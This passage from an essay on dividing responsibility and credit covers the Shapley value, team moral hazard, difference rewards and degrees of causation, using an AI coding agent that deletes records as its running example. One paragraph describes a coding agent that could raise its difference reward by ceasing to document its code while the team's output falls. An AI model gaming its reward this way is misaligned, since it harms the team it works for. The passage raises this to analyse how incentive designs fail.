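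*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among agents. *HANSARD* (2026) assigns responsibility by replaying a recorded incident with one agent suppressed and letting the others compensate.

In *Courteous Anticipation* (2026), a robot considers how its actions will affect the later tasks of every robot that shares its space. In one example, it cleans a dirty bowl and puts it near the sink because this reduces the robots' total work. The robot counts all the extra work it causes the others, not just a share, but it can still act because it also counts the work it saves them. An exact calculation would have to simulate every possible sequence of tasks for all the robots together, which soon becomes impractical. The method instead adds up separate estimates of this work when the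 robot plans, so the existing estimators don't need retraining when robots join or leave the team.

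## Dividing the total with the Shapley value

In the corridor case, RECON assigned the third robot 2 of the 10 penalty units, although that robot made no difference. The Shapley value would assign it none and the other two robots 5 each. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the value in 1953 to define what each player can expect to gain from a cooperative game, and people now use it to divide profits, costs, credit and blame.

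### The formula

The Shapley value averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the formula for n contributors:

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S that contains i, of [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

φᵢ is contributor i's share, |S| is the number of contributors in S, and an exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 3! is 6. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the other members of S come before i. The second is the difference i makes by joining them. Full counting uses only one of these differences, the one where i joins last.

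Two contributors can be added in only two orders. The table shows the calculation for the deleted-records case and for a variant in which the engineer, without the agent, would have written her own script and lost 20 records, so v({H}) is 20.

| Order of joining | Engineer adds | Agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Original case, engineer first | 0 | 100 |
| Original case, agent first | 100 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **50** |
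| Variant, engineer first | 20 | 80 |
| Variant, agent first | 100 | 0 |
| **Average** | **60** | **40** |

In the variant, the full counts are 100 for the engineer and 80 for the agent, which together exceed the loss by 80. Subtracting half of that excess from each count gives the Shapley values, 60 and 40. This shortcut works for any two contributors. In the example of the Against Malaria Foundation and the Gates Foundation, the full counts together exceed the total by $0.2 million. Subtracting $0.1 million from each leaves $1.1 million and $0.3 million respectively, as *Shapley values* reports. When the full counts sum to less than the total, each Shapley value is the full count plus half the shortfall.

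### Four axioms

The averaging may look like one reasonable choice among many, but it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
2. Symmetry: two contributors that would add the same amount to every set of others get equal shares.
3. Null player: a contributor that never adds anything to any set gets nothing.
4. Additivity: if an outcome is the sum of two others, each contributor's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

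Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that for a given v, it is enough to impose these conditions on the smaller cases in which only some of the contributors may take part, and on sums and differences of those cases. One doesn't have to impose them on every conceivable case.

The axioms determine the shares in the variant without the formula. The engineer would have lost 20 of the 100 records by herself. The agent is a null player for those, so she gets all 20. Losing the other 80 required both contributors, so they are symmetric for those and get 40 each. By additivity, the engineer's total is 60 and the agent's is 40. The same reasoning shows why the Shapley value divides the total equally whenever every contribution is necessary.

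Additivity is the least obvious of the four conditions. Sempere links it to the idea that the order in which people act shouldn't affect their shares, and suspects that readers will object to it most. Triantafyllou and colleagues restate a result that replaces additivity and the null player condition with the requirement that a contributor's share depend only on what it adds to each set of other contributors, and never fall when those amounts rise. The Shapley value is still the only division that meets this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry.

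Symmetry can be questionable too, because it compares contributors only by the values of v(S). An engineer's share is 50 records whether they skipped a required test or tested the script carefully and missed an obscure fault. Anyone who thinks carelessness should increase a share has to reject symmetry or adjust the result afterwards.

The Shapley value's shares always add up to the total, which gives it an advantage when an outcome is overdetermined. Sempere imagines ten people who each replicate and release GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The first release does all the damage, which totals 10 million units. Each person's full count is zero, but the Shapley value assigns each person 1 million.

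### Who is on the list?

The formula divides the total among the contributors on a list, but it doesn't say who belongs on that list. In the deleted-records case, the engineer's share ranges from a quarter of the loss to all of it:

| Contributors on the list | Engineer's share | Each other contributor's share | Engineer's full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer only, with the agent as her tool | 100 | – | 100 |
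| Engineer and agent | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| User (the engineer), deployer, developer and model | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Engineer and three necessary copies of a model | 25 | 25 | 100 |

If the company treats the agent as a tool, the faulty script is part of the engineer's circumstances, like the database, and v({H}) is 100. In the third row, the developer is the firm that trained the model and the deployer is the firm that offers it as a coding agent. Both were necessary, so each gets a quarter. But the developer's contribution was to supply the model, so listing the developer and the model separately gives the AI side two shares for what is arguably one contribution.

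The last row is more troubling, because the deployer chooses the number of copies. Suppose the deployer has one copy of the model write the script, a second check it and a third approve it, and all three have to let the fault through. The engineer does what she did before, but her share is half what it was when she worked with one agent. With 99 necessary copies, her share would be one record, though her full count would still be 100.

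Sempere found a similar effect in an invented vaccination campaign. An Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them, and a small charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise the figure to 35%. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government consists of ten necessary agencies, the charity's value is about 45,000. Its cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although its work is the same. The charity still looks more cost-effective than the agencies, which spend about $17 per vaccination, but the ranking could have flipped if the costs had been closer.

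A stand-by can also change the shares. Suppose a second AI agent did nothing, but would have written the same faulty script if the first had been unavailable. If it goes on the list, the engineer's share is two thirds and each agent's is one sixth, so the idle agent bears as much as the one that wrote the script. The same happens in Sempere's example of a job with several equally qualified applicants, where those who don't get the job have the same Shapley value as the one who does.

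Although nothing the idle agent did caused the loss, it still affects the baseline when it is left off the list. Without the first agent, the engineer would have got the same script from the second, so v({H}) is 100. The engineer's share is then 100 and the first agent's is 0. The Shapley value therefore corrects the zero counts in overdetermined cases only if the substitutes are on the list.

A longer list also requires more estimates. Full counts for ten contributors need eleven values of v: the actual outcome and the outcome without each contributor in turn. The Shapley value needs up to 1,024, one for every possible set of contributors, and only the value for all ten comes from what happened. Sampling some of the orders reduces the computing time, but someone still has to estimate what two or three of the ten would have done without the rest.

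### A person or a robot

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* objects to shares because they depend on who is on the list of contributors. Suppose you can pay $100 to a person who delivers medicine that saves someone's life, or pay $100 to a robot that does the same. If people share credit but robots don't, you get credit for half a life in the first case and a whole life in the second, so paying the robot looks twice as good even though the patient survives either way. The blogger adds that the helper could be an octopus or a baby, and thinks any line between helpers who take a share and those who don't would be "ridiculously arbitrary".

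Somebody who wanted to keep the shares could add the robot to the list of players, and you would then get half a life in both cases. But the delivery might also have failed without the van, the road or the battery, and v(S) can be defined for any of them. The null player axiom doesn't exclude them, because they make a difference. If everything necessary goes on the list, every share shrinks towards zero.

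This is a convincing objection to choosing by shares. Full counting gives one life whether a person or a robot makes the delivery. The objection has less force when the shares serve a purpose that distinguishes people from machines. A firm dividing a bonus can leave out the robot without being arbitrary, because a robot has no use for money. Leaving it out also doesn't imply that the firm should replace its couriers with robots to make each remaining bonus more deserved.

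For AI agents, the list of contributors often depends on the purpose of the count. A company that wants to know which part of its process to change might list the script, the missing test and the access rights, regardless of who was responsible for them. A company deciding whom to bill would list only parties that can pay. Both could use the Shapley value and get different figures for the engineer without either being wrong. But the figures shouldn't appear side by side as if they measured the same thing.

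### Acting as a bloc

Contributors can also increase their shares without adding to the total, by changing how they take part. Suppose a company needs an AI agent for a project worth 100 and could hire one from either of two vendors. The company's Shapley value is about 67 and each vendor's is about 17, so the vendors' combined value is about 33. If the vendors agree that neither will work unless the company hires both, all three parties become necessary. Each then gets a third, and the vendors' combined value doubles to about 67. If the vendors merged into one firm instead, they would get 50.

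Merging doesn't always raise the players' combined value. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, analyses contracts that give one of two players control of both players' resources, and finds that the profit depends on how the other players affect how much those two complement each other. The company makes the two vendors substitutes because it needs only one of them, so merging raises their combined value. If it had needed both, they would have had a combined 67 as separate firms and 50 after merging.

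The motives are reversed for a harm, because everybody wants a smaller share. Three necessary copies of a model are assigned 75 of the 100 lost records if they count separately, but 50 if they count as one agent. A developer that has to pay for its model's share would want the copies counted as one agent, and the engineer would want them counted separately.

### How far a team fell short

The calculations so far are based on what would have happened if some contributors had been absent. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead calculate how much a team's performance would have improved if some of its agents had switched to the best policies open to them while the others kept theirs. They compare five ways of using these results to assign blame.

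Marginal contribution counts only switches that a single agent could make alone. The Shapley value averages the improvement that an agent's switch adds across all the orders in which the agents could switch. The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, averages the same amounts but gives every set of other agents equal weight, so its results need not add up to the total. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than the improvement it could have made by itself. The fifth method, average participation, is the paper's own proposal. It divides the improvement each possible group could have made equally among the group's members who matter to at least one group, then averages the results over all groups.

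One of their two test settings is a graph with an upper and a lower level, through which four agents move. At each step, the team scores +1 if at least m agents choose the lower level and −1 if fewer do. All four always choose the upper level, so the team always fails. Raising m increases the number of agents that have to change together. With the team's whole loss set to 1, the formulas give these totals of blame:

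| Agents that must change (m) | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 1 |

Marginal contributions add up to four times the loss when one agent's change is enough, but to zero when two or more agents have to change together. The Banzhaf index assigns more than the loss in the middle rows and less in the others. Only the Shapley value always assigns exactly the loss.

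Their other setting shows a weakness of the Shapley value. Two agents steer one figure across a grid with dangerous squares. The first chooses the moves, and the second can override it, which incurs a penalty. The second decides when to do so using a model of the first's behavior that may be wrong. A blame method that rewards good decisions would assign the second agent the least blame when its model is correct. Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which are identical for two agents, did not.

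An invented case shows how this can happen. An AI agent can write an ambitious script, worth 100 if the engineer reviews it and 0 if she doesn't, or a cautious one, worth 40 with a review and 30 without. The engineer never reviews anything, so the agent does better by writing the cautious script. Its blame is as follows:

| | Ambitious script | Cautious script |
|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with the best possible result | 100 | 70 |
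| Agent's blame, marginal contribution | 30 | 0 |
| Agent's blame, Shapley value | 15 | 30 |
| Agent's blame, average participation | 27 | 12 |

The agent's Shapley value is the average of two shortfalls. The first is how much better the agent could have done with this engineer, which is 30 for the ambitious script and 0 for the cautious one. The second is how far its script would fall short of the best possible result with a perfect engineer, which is 0 for the ambitious script and 60 for the cautious one. The agent's blame therefore doubles, from 15 to 30, when it adapts sensibly to a careless colleague by writing the cautious script.

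Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this while satisfying efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition. Average participation avoids it in this case by giving up efficiency. It assigns the engineer and the agent together only about 27 of the 70 units lost with the cautious script, so a company that had to account for the whole loss would have about 43 units assigned to nobody.

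They also consider an investigator who has to estimate how the agents behaved. Applying the Shapley value to a best guess typically assigned some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They propose giving each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence, following the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This protects each agent but leaves more of the loss unassigned. Average participation was the least sensitive to uncertainty, while marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality soon assigned no blame. These are small simulations with known rules, so they illustrate the formulas' properties but can't show what blame people would accept as fair. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose.

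### Two cars in the snow

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, published in May 2026, Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. If neither brakes, they crash. The first car has a 20% chance of failing to stop when it brakes, and the second has a 60% chance. They crash only if both fail to stop.

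Suppose neither car brakes. To calculate v(S), one has to say what the cars outside S do, and Mu and Najib assume that they do whatever makes the crash least likely. This is the worst case for any claim that the cars in S would have caused the crash by themselves. If only the first car refuses to brake, the second brakes and fails 60% of the time, so v is 0.6. If only the second refuses, v is 0.2. If both brake, they still crash with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The Shapley values are

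first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The two cars' Shapley shares sum to 0.88 rather than 1, because a risk of 0.12 would have remained whatever the cars did. The full counts are 0.8 and 0.4, which sum to 1.2. The first car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. If both cars brake and crash anyway, neither bears any responsibility.

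The assumption about outsiders changes the shares in the earlier variant, where the engineer would have lost 20 records if the agent had been absent. Mu and Najib's rule instead assumes that an agent outside the set does its best to prevent the loss, so it gives her a sound script. This lowers v({H}) to 0 and changes the shares from 60 and 40 to 50 and 50. The rule therefore compares each party's conduct with a world in which everyone else behaves as well as possible, although real colleagues rarely do.

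Mu and Najib also claim that a party's responsibility never falls when the outcome is broadened, as long as the broader outcome was avoidable, but a simple case contradicts this. An AI agent fills a server's disk, and the engineer has to delete one of two databases to keep the server running. She deletes the first. She and the agent each bear ½ of the responsibility for the loss of the first database, since she could have deleted the second and the agent could have left the disk alone. For the loss of at least one database, the agent bears 1 and she bears 0, because once the disk was full she could not have saved both. These verdicts are sensible, since she decided only which database to lose, but her responsibility drops from ½ to 0 when the outcome is broadened. The drop comes from the assumption about outsiders, who can avoid each loss separately but not both at once.

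### What each party should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley-based blame tends to fall on whoever contributes more to a task, which may not match people's sense of responsibility in joint work. They also object that existing methods measure blame by the actual probabilities of outcomes rather than by what people can reasonably expect an AI to know.

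The first objection applies most clearly when one party does most of the work. An agent that writes ninety of a team's hundred scripts will probably be involved in most of the failures, even if it is more careful than anyone else. Dividing its blame by the number of scripts it wrote would address that and still use the Shapley value. The second objection is harder to answer, because v(S) contains no information about what anyone knew.

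Their framework covers systems in which an AI makes the decisions it is confident about and passes the others to a person. It first measures how much this arrangement raises the chance of a wrong decision compared with leaving everything to the person, and reduces the blame if the arrangement saves money. For a particular mistake, it then asks whether the person working alone would have made it too, and whether the AI flagged the case for review:

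| | AI flagged the case | AI did not flag the case |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone would also have been wrong | The person is responsible | The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible |
| The person alone would have been right | The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible | The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible |

The top right cell departs furthest from both full counting and the Shapley value. Suppose an AI grades an essay confidently and wrongly, and the teacher would have given it the same wrong grade. Asking her would have changed nothing, so full counting assigns zero to the AI's failure to ask. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI responsible, because it should always consider that a person might help. This is closer to a rule about proper conduct than to a measure of contribution. It identifies who is responsible but not by how much,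 so if the wrong grade cost $1,000 to correct, the table wouldn't show how much of that the designer owed.

The bottom left cell is less convincing. The framework holds the AI responsible for avoidable mistakes because it could have prevented them by flagging the case, or by flagging it more effectively. In this cell, though, the AI did flag the case. The teacher saw its suggested grade along with the essay, and the suggestion led her to a mistake she wouldn't have made alone. Both the suggestion and her decision to follow it were necessary for the wrong grade, yet the framework assigns her no responsibility.

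## Why shares that add up can distort incentives

The Shapley value and alternative sharing rules divide an outcome that has already happened, but contributors who know the rule in advance can respond to it. People respond when their pay depends on their share, and an AI agent responds when its designer uses the share as its reward. A rule that divides the total sensibly afterwards can therefore lead contributors to work too little or choose the wrong method.

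### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

Computer scientists face this problem when they train groups of software agents that each learn to increase their own reward. They have to choose rewards that lead the whole group to do well. Wolpert and Tumer (2001) study a family of such rewards in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. The simplest uses each agent's full count as its reward. Later researchers, including Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, call this a difference reward.

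Let G be the group's result, a the agent's action and o the actions of all the others. The agent's reward is

D(a, o) = G(a, o) − G(nothing, o)

If the agent switches from a to a′ while the others carry on as before, the last term stays the same, so

D(a′, o) − D(a, o) = G(a′, o) − G(a, o)

Whatever raises the agent's reward therefore raises the group's result, G, by the same amount. This holds for each agent separately, so the rewards don't have to add up to G. If a result worth 100 needs two agents, each receives 100. This works in training because rewards are only numbers, so the designer doesn't have to find the extra 100 anywhere.

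Wolpert and Tumer show that the designer can subtract a different term and still keep the reward in line with the group's result, as long as the agent can't influence that term. The choice mainly affects how easily the agent learns. If the designer subtracts nothing and gives every agent the whole result, an agent in a large group can hardly tell whether the result improved because of its own action. If 100 agents each add a separate amount to the total, the total mixes one agent's effect with those of 99 others, while that agent's difference reward contains only its own effect. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to stock options, which motivate employees better in a small company because employees there can see how their work affects the share price.

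In one test problem, players choose which night of the week to visit a bar that is dull when nearly empty and unpleasant when crowded. Difference rewards had produced results up to orders of magnitude better than giving everyone the total. This advantage disappears when every contribution is strictly necessary, because each agent's difference reward equals the whole result.

The alignment also fails if an agent can change what the group would achieve without it. Suppose a team produces 100 units of work a month with a coding agent and would produce 70 without it, so the agent's reward is 30. If the agent stops documenting its code, the team might produce 95 with it but only 40 without. The team is worse off, yet the agent's reward rises to 55. The short proof doesn't cover this case because the agent's earlier actions changed the term the designer subtracts.

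A fixed share of the result passes the same test as a difference reward, since a twentieth of G rises whenever G does. Shares distort choices when the contributor has to give something up to act, or when the size of the share depends on how the contributor does the work.

### Teams that can see only their total output

When a team shares its output, a member who works harder puts in all the extra effort but receives only part of what it produces. The economist Bengt Holmstrom argued in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that controlling the resulting free riding may require payments that don't add up to the output.

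Holmstrom's theorem concerns a team that can observe its total output but not each member's effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmstrom's article, lists the assumptions. Output and each member's cost rise smoothly with that member's effort. The efficient efforts, which maximise the surplus (output minus everyone's costs), require some work from everyone. Pay depends only on total output. Under these conditions, no rule that always pays out exactly the output can make every member choose the efficient effort, even when the others do. This is true even of rules that fine people or make pay jump at certain levels of output.

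Suppose an engineer puts effort a into a project, and an AI vendor puts in effort b by paying for testing and computing time. Output is a + b, and their costs are a²/2 and b²/2. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 to output, and its marginal cost equals the effort already made. Both should therefore raise their effort to 1, which gives an output of 2, costs of 0.5 each and a surplus of 1.

If they split the output equally, each receives only half of what its extra effort adds, so each stops at 0.5. Other payments lead to other efforts:

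| What each receives | Effort of each | Output | Surplus | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the output | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The whole output | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Its own full count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Paying each party the whole output restores the efficient effort, but someone has to pay 4 for a project that yields 2. The scheme in the last row produces the same effort without overpaying. Without the engineer the output would be b, so her full count is a, and the vendor's is b. These counts add up to the output because the two contributions are independent. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't rule this out, because paying by full count requires knowing a and b separately. The waste in the first row therefore comes from dividing the output without knowing how much each party produced.

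The lost surplus grows quickly with the size of the team. With n members and equal shares, each member chooses an effort of 1/n. A team of twenty could produce a surplus of 10 but produces only 0.975.

Changing how the total is divided can't restore efficient effort as long as pay depends only on that total. *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros 1989) demonstrates this for the same two-person example. Suppose both people are at an effort of 1 and one cuts effort to 0.9. Output falls by 0.1, and that person saves 0.095 in costs. To deter this, the person's pay has to fall by at least 0.095. But nobody can tell who cut effort, so both have to lose at least that much, or 0.19 together. A rule that always pays out the whole output can reduce their combined pay by only 0.1. Border proves the general theorem in the same way. With n members, combined pay would have to fall by about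 n times the lost output.

An outsider could take the missing amount. Suppose the engineer and the vendor each receive 1 if output reaches 2, and otherwise the outsider keeps whatever they produced. Neither gains by doing less, and when both do their part the payments add up to exactly 2. Economists call the outsider a budget-breaker. Holmstrom saw this as a reason to expect firms whose owners and workers are partly separate to do better than partnerships.

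Legros objects that the scheme depends on believing that the partners would really give up the money, and that real partnerships generally share all their profit. Another problem is that the outsider would do best if output came to 1.9, because he would keep all of it. And if the vendor does nothing, the engineer would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn her payment of 1, so it is also stable for both to do nothing.

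### How much is really lost?

Legros and Matthews (1993) argued that free riding may do less damage to partnerships than economists had thought. One of their results concerns teams whose members choose among a limited number of effort levels. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate it with three people who each either work or don't. Suppose they produce 100 if all three work, but 80, 70 or 60 if one doesn't, depending on who it is. The team can then tell from the total who didn't work, fine that person and give the money to the other two, so the payments always add up to the output and everybody works. Often the team only needs to identify one person who did not shirk, who can then collect fines from the rest.

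When effort varies smoothly, a team can still come close to the efficient result. The MIT notes use the a + b example again. In terms of the engineer and the vendor, it works as follows:

1. The vendor always chooses an effort of 1. The engineer usually does too, but with a 1% chance she does nothing and with a 1% chance she chooses 2.
2. As long as output is between 1 and 3, the engineer receives exactly the cost of her effort and the vendor receives the rest. She breaks even whatever she does, so she is willing to randomise.
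3. Output below 1 or above 3 means that the vendor has departed from the plan. It then pays a large fine to the engineer.

If the vendor slackens at all, it pays the fine whenever the engineer does nothing. The average surplus is 0.99, and the payments always add up to the output. But the fine has to be about 25, more than twelve times the efficient output. Cutting the engineer's two chances to 0.1% each raises the average surplus to 0.999 and the fine to about 250. The notes also call the behaviour "unnatural", which seems fair. Holmstrom's theorem rules out exact efficiency, but how much a team must lose in practice depends partly on how large a fine its members could pay.

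### When the smaller effort sets the output

The a + b example leaves out joint necessity, because either party can produce something alone. Suppose instead that the engineer and the vendor each prepare one side of a data transfer, and a record can move only when both sides are ready. Output is then the smaller of a and b. The costs are the same as before.

Now neither should put in more effort than the other. If both choose an effort e, output is e and their combined cost is e². The surplus, e − e², is highest at e = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

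Half shares can sustain an effort of 0.5 from both. Suppose the vendor chooses 0.5. Up to that level, each extra unit of the engineer's effort brings her half a unit of output, which is at least enough to make up for the added effort. Beyond it, more effort adds no output, so she also stops at 0.5. Half shares can also sustain any lower level of effort that both choose, including zero, because neither can raise output alone.

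Full counting allows too much effort as well as too little. Each party counts the whole output, so a payer would need twice the output to reward both. Each will now match the other's effort up to 1. If both choose 1, output is 1, their costs add up to 1 and the surplus is 0. Neither would gain by cutting back alone, because the lost output would exceed the savings in costs. Like the twenty people in Sempere's joint project, they are stuck unless both change.

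When output is a + b, each party's last unit of effort adds 1 to output, so the efficient plan has each party work until that unit costs 1. When output is the smaller of a and b, raising it by 1 takes another unit of effort from both parties, so the efficient plan has them work until the costs of their last units add up to 1. Shares that add up to 1 can cover these costs in the second case but not in the first, where they total 2.

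Legros gives a test that agrees with this. It starts with a level of output that each partner could bring about by changing only its own effort, then subtracts the total cost of the partners' efforts if each made that change. If the result exceeds the efficient surplus, no division of the output sustains the efficient efforts. When output is a + b, either partner could lower it to 1.5 by dropping from 1 to 0.5. Those lower efforts would cost 0.125 each, and 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 is more than the efficient surplus of 1, so no division works. When output is the smaller effort, either partner could lower it to 0.3, and 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 is less than the efficient surplus of 0.25. The result can never exceed the efficient surplus in this case, because output would be the same if both partners lowered their efforts together, and no pair of efforts gives a larger surplus than the efficient pair. Legros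 and Matthews also list this technology, which economists call Leontief, among those in which a partnership can be fully efficient.

Equal shares work here only because the costs are equal. Suppose each level of effort costs the engineer three times as much as it costs the vendor. The efficient effort is then 0.25 each, with a surplus of 0.125. If the engineer gets half the output, she stops at an effort of one sixth, and the surplus is about 0.111. She would need three quarters of the output to raise her effort to 0.25. The Shapley value of the output would still give her half, because both contributions are equally necessary and v(S) doesn't include their costs. So the Shapley value may be inefficient even where another division that adds up can be efficient.

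### Choosing a method for the credit it brings

A contributor may also have a choice of methods. A software engineer can add a feature by using an existing library or by writing her own version, and her choice affects whose work gets the credit. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) ask whether any fair rule for credit would lead her to choose the method that is best for everyone.

In their model, a creator chooses among several routes to the same kind of result. For each route x, v(S, x) is the value that the contributors in the set S provide. This value is never negative, and adding contributors never reduces it. Once the creator has chosen, a rule assigns everyone a credit of zero or more. The rule should meet three conditions, two of which come from the Shapley value. Efficiency here requires the credits to add up to the value of the chosen route, and nullity here denies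 credit only to a person who adds nothing on any route. The third condition, submodularity, means that overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit when they are considered together.

Submodularity is defined using any two value functions, v and w, and two new functions built from them. One new function takes the larger of their two values in every case, and the other takes the smaller. Each person's credits under the new functions must add up to no more than that person's credits under v and w. Additivity, one of the Shapley value's axioms, is stricter because it requires the two sums to be equal.

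Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that no rule meeting all three conditions always leads the creator to the most valuable route, even if she makes some difference on at least one route. They first split the value function into a part for the route she chose and a part for all the other routes. The second part is worth nothing on the chosen route, so by efficiency nobody gets any credit from it. By submodularity, nobody's credit under the whole function can then exceed what they get from the first part alone. Since the credits add up to the same total in both cases, each person's credit must be the same in both. Credit therefore depends only on the route she took.

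For the second step, suppose a feature built with the library is worth 100, all of it due to the library's author, while the engineer's own version is worth 1, all of it due to her. If she is credited only for what she adds on the route she takes, she gets nothing for using the library and 1 for writing her own version. She therefore writes her own, and users lose 99% of the value they could have had. Her version could be worth any small amount above zero, so the loss under such a rule can get arbitrarily close to 100%. If both versions were worth 100, she would get 100 for writing her own and nothing for using the library.

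Dropping submodularity can avoid this distortion. Doron-Arad and Mossel call a person influential if that person adds something on at least one route, and propose dividing the value of the chosen route equally among all influential people. The number of influential people doesn't depend on which route the creator chooses, so she gets the most credit by choosing the most valuable one.

| | Using the library | Writing her own version |
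|---|---|---|
| Value to users | 100 | 1 |
| Engineer's credit under the three conditions | 0 | 1 |
| Engineer's credit, split among the influential | 50 | 0.5 |
| Engineer's full count, if nobody else would build the feature | 100 | 1 |
| Engineer's full count, if somebody else would build it with the library | 0 | −99 |

This rule breaks submodularity because it gives the library's author 0.5 even if the engineer writes her own version. He earns nothing from her version alone or from a library that nobody used, but he gets credit when the two are counted together. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare the rule to scientific citations and lists of software dependencies, which acknowledge relevant work without giving each item a weight. The comparison is loose, because a list of dependencies normally contains only what the software uses. Another rule also works, and it gives larger shares to influential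 people who could produce more on their own.

The last two rows of the table show that full counting also leads the engineer to use the library. Using the library is better by 99, whether or not somebody else would build the feature. This holds only if she measures both routes against the same baseline. If she instead measured each route against what the others would provide on that route without her, she would count 0 for the library and 1 for her own version, and make the same mistake as before. The theorem doesn't cover full counting with a common baseline, because these counts can be negative and don't have to add up to the total.

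The size of the waste also depends on an unusual assumption in the example, that the library's author provides the whole 100 even if the engineer does nothing. Her decision to use his library therefore earns her no credit. If nobody would get the feature without her, the two are jointly necessary, and the Shapley value gives her 50. She would then use the library unless her own version were worth more than 50. With four other necessary contributors instead of one, she would get 20 and prefer a version of her own worth 21. The distortion remains, but when a creator is necessary on every route, the Shapley value never leads her to choose a route worth less than the value of the best one divided by the number of contributors. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that their result leaves people free to use counterfactuals when they define the value function.

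The model has a single creator, and everyone else's work is already finished, so it leaves out whether the author would have written the library if he had expected a different share. It also doesn't count the creator's effort against her payoff, so it omits the problem that Holmstrom studied. Suppose adapting the library takes the engineer 60 units of work and writing her own version takes none. The library is still much better overall, with a surplus of 40 against 1. But the equal split gives her only 50 for using it, which leaves her 10 worse off than if she had done nothing, so she writes her own version and collects 0.5.

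## Full responsibility and divided liability

A designer can adopt or drop a rule for credit depending on its effects. The designer would have less choice if there were a fact about how much of an outcome each contributor caused, because a rule could then divide the total accordingly. Philosophers disagree about whether such a fact exists.

### More of a cause, or a cause of more?

People often talk as if some causes were stronger than others. Demirtas (2022) defends this way of talking in *Causation comes in degrees*, giving the example of asking which of two factories contributed more to the pollution of a river. A common defence appeals to practices that seem reasonable. For example, it seems reasonable to blame a texting driver more than the attentive driver he collided with, and defenders argue that this makes sense only if the texting driver was more of a cause of the crash.

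Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, call this the Practice Argument. They accept the practice but deny that it requires degrees of causation. They point out that philosophers have measured the strength of a cause in at least seven ways, and that the two main ones conflict. Degree of necessity is roughly how much less likely the outcome would have been without the cause. Degree of sufficiency is how close the cause came to guaranteeing the outcome. When lightning starts a forest fire, oxygen scores higher on necessity, because nothing burns without oxygen, but a careless smoker might have started the fire without the lightning. The lightning scores higher on sufficiency, because forests always contain oxygen but seldom burn.

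Anyone who calls one cause stronger than another has to say what makes it stronger. Baron and colleagues argue that this feature, whatever it is, can justify the blame directly, without the claim that one thing is "more of a cause" than another.

They illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. Three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's liquid stays in the water, all of Y's evaporates, and all but one drop of Z's evaporates. X seems more to blame than Z, which might suggest that X was more of a cause of the pollution. But it is enough to say that X caused more *pollution*. The amount of harm differs between them, and nobody has to add that X caused it to a higher degree. (Anyone who thinks, as Parfit did, that guilt depends on what people intended may doubt that evaporation makes any difference to blame.)

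This answer works for the lake because the pollution comes in separate amounts. It doesn't work for the 100 deleted records, because each deletion needed both the script and the decision to run it, so neither party caused more of the loss than the other. The other measures don't settle how to divide the loss either. Suppose again that there was a 30% chance that somebody would run the script, and that 2% of the scripts the engineer runs untested have a fault like this one.

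| Measure | Agent's script | Engineer's decision | Stronger cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that depended on it | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Chance of the loss without it | 0% | 0% | Neither |
| Chance of the loss, given it alone | 30% | 2% | Agent's script |
| Closeness in time to the loss | Earlier | Later | Engineer's decision |

Dividing the loss in proportion to the third row would assign the agent about 94 records. If 30% of the scripts had such a fault, the agent's share would drop to 50, so an agent could reduce its share by becoming less reliable. The engineer's larger share makes some sense, since running untested scripts from an unreliable source is more careless, but the agent's unreliability is no reason to reduce its own share.

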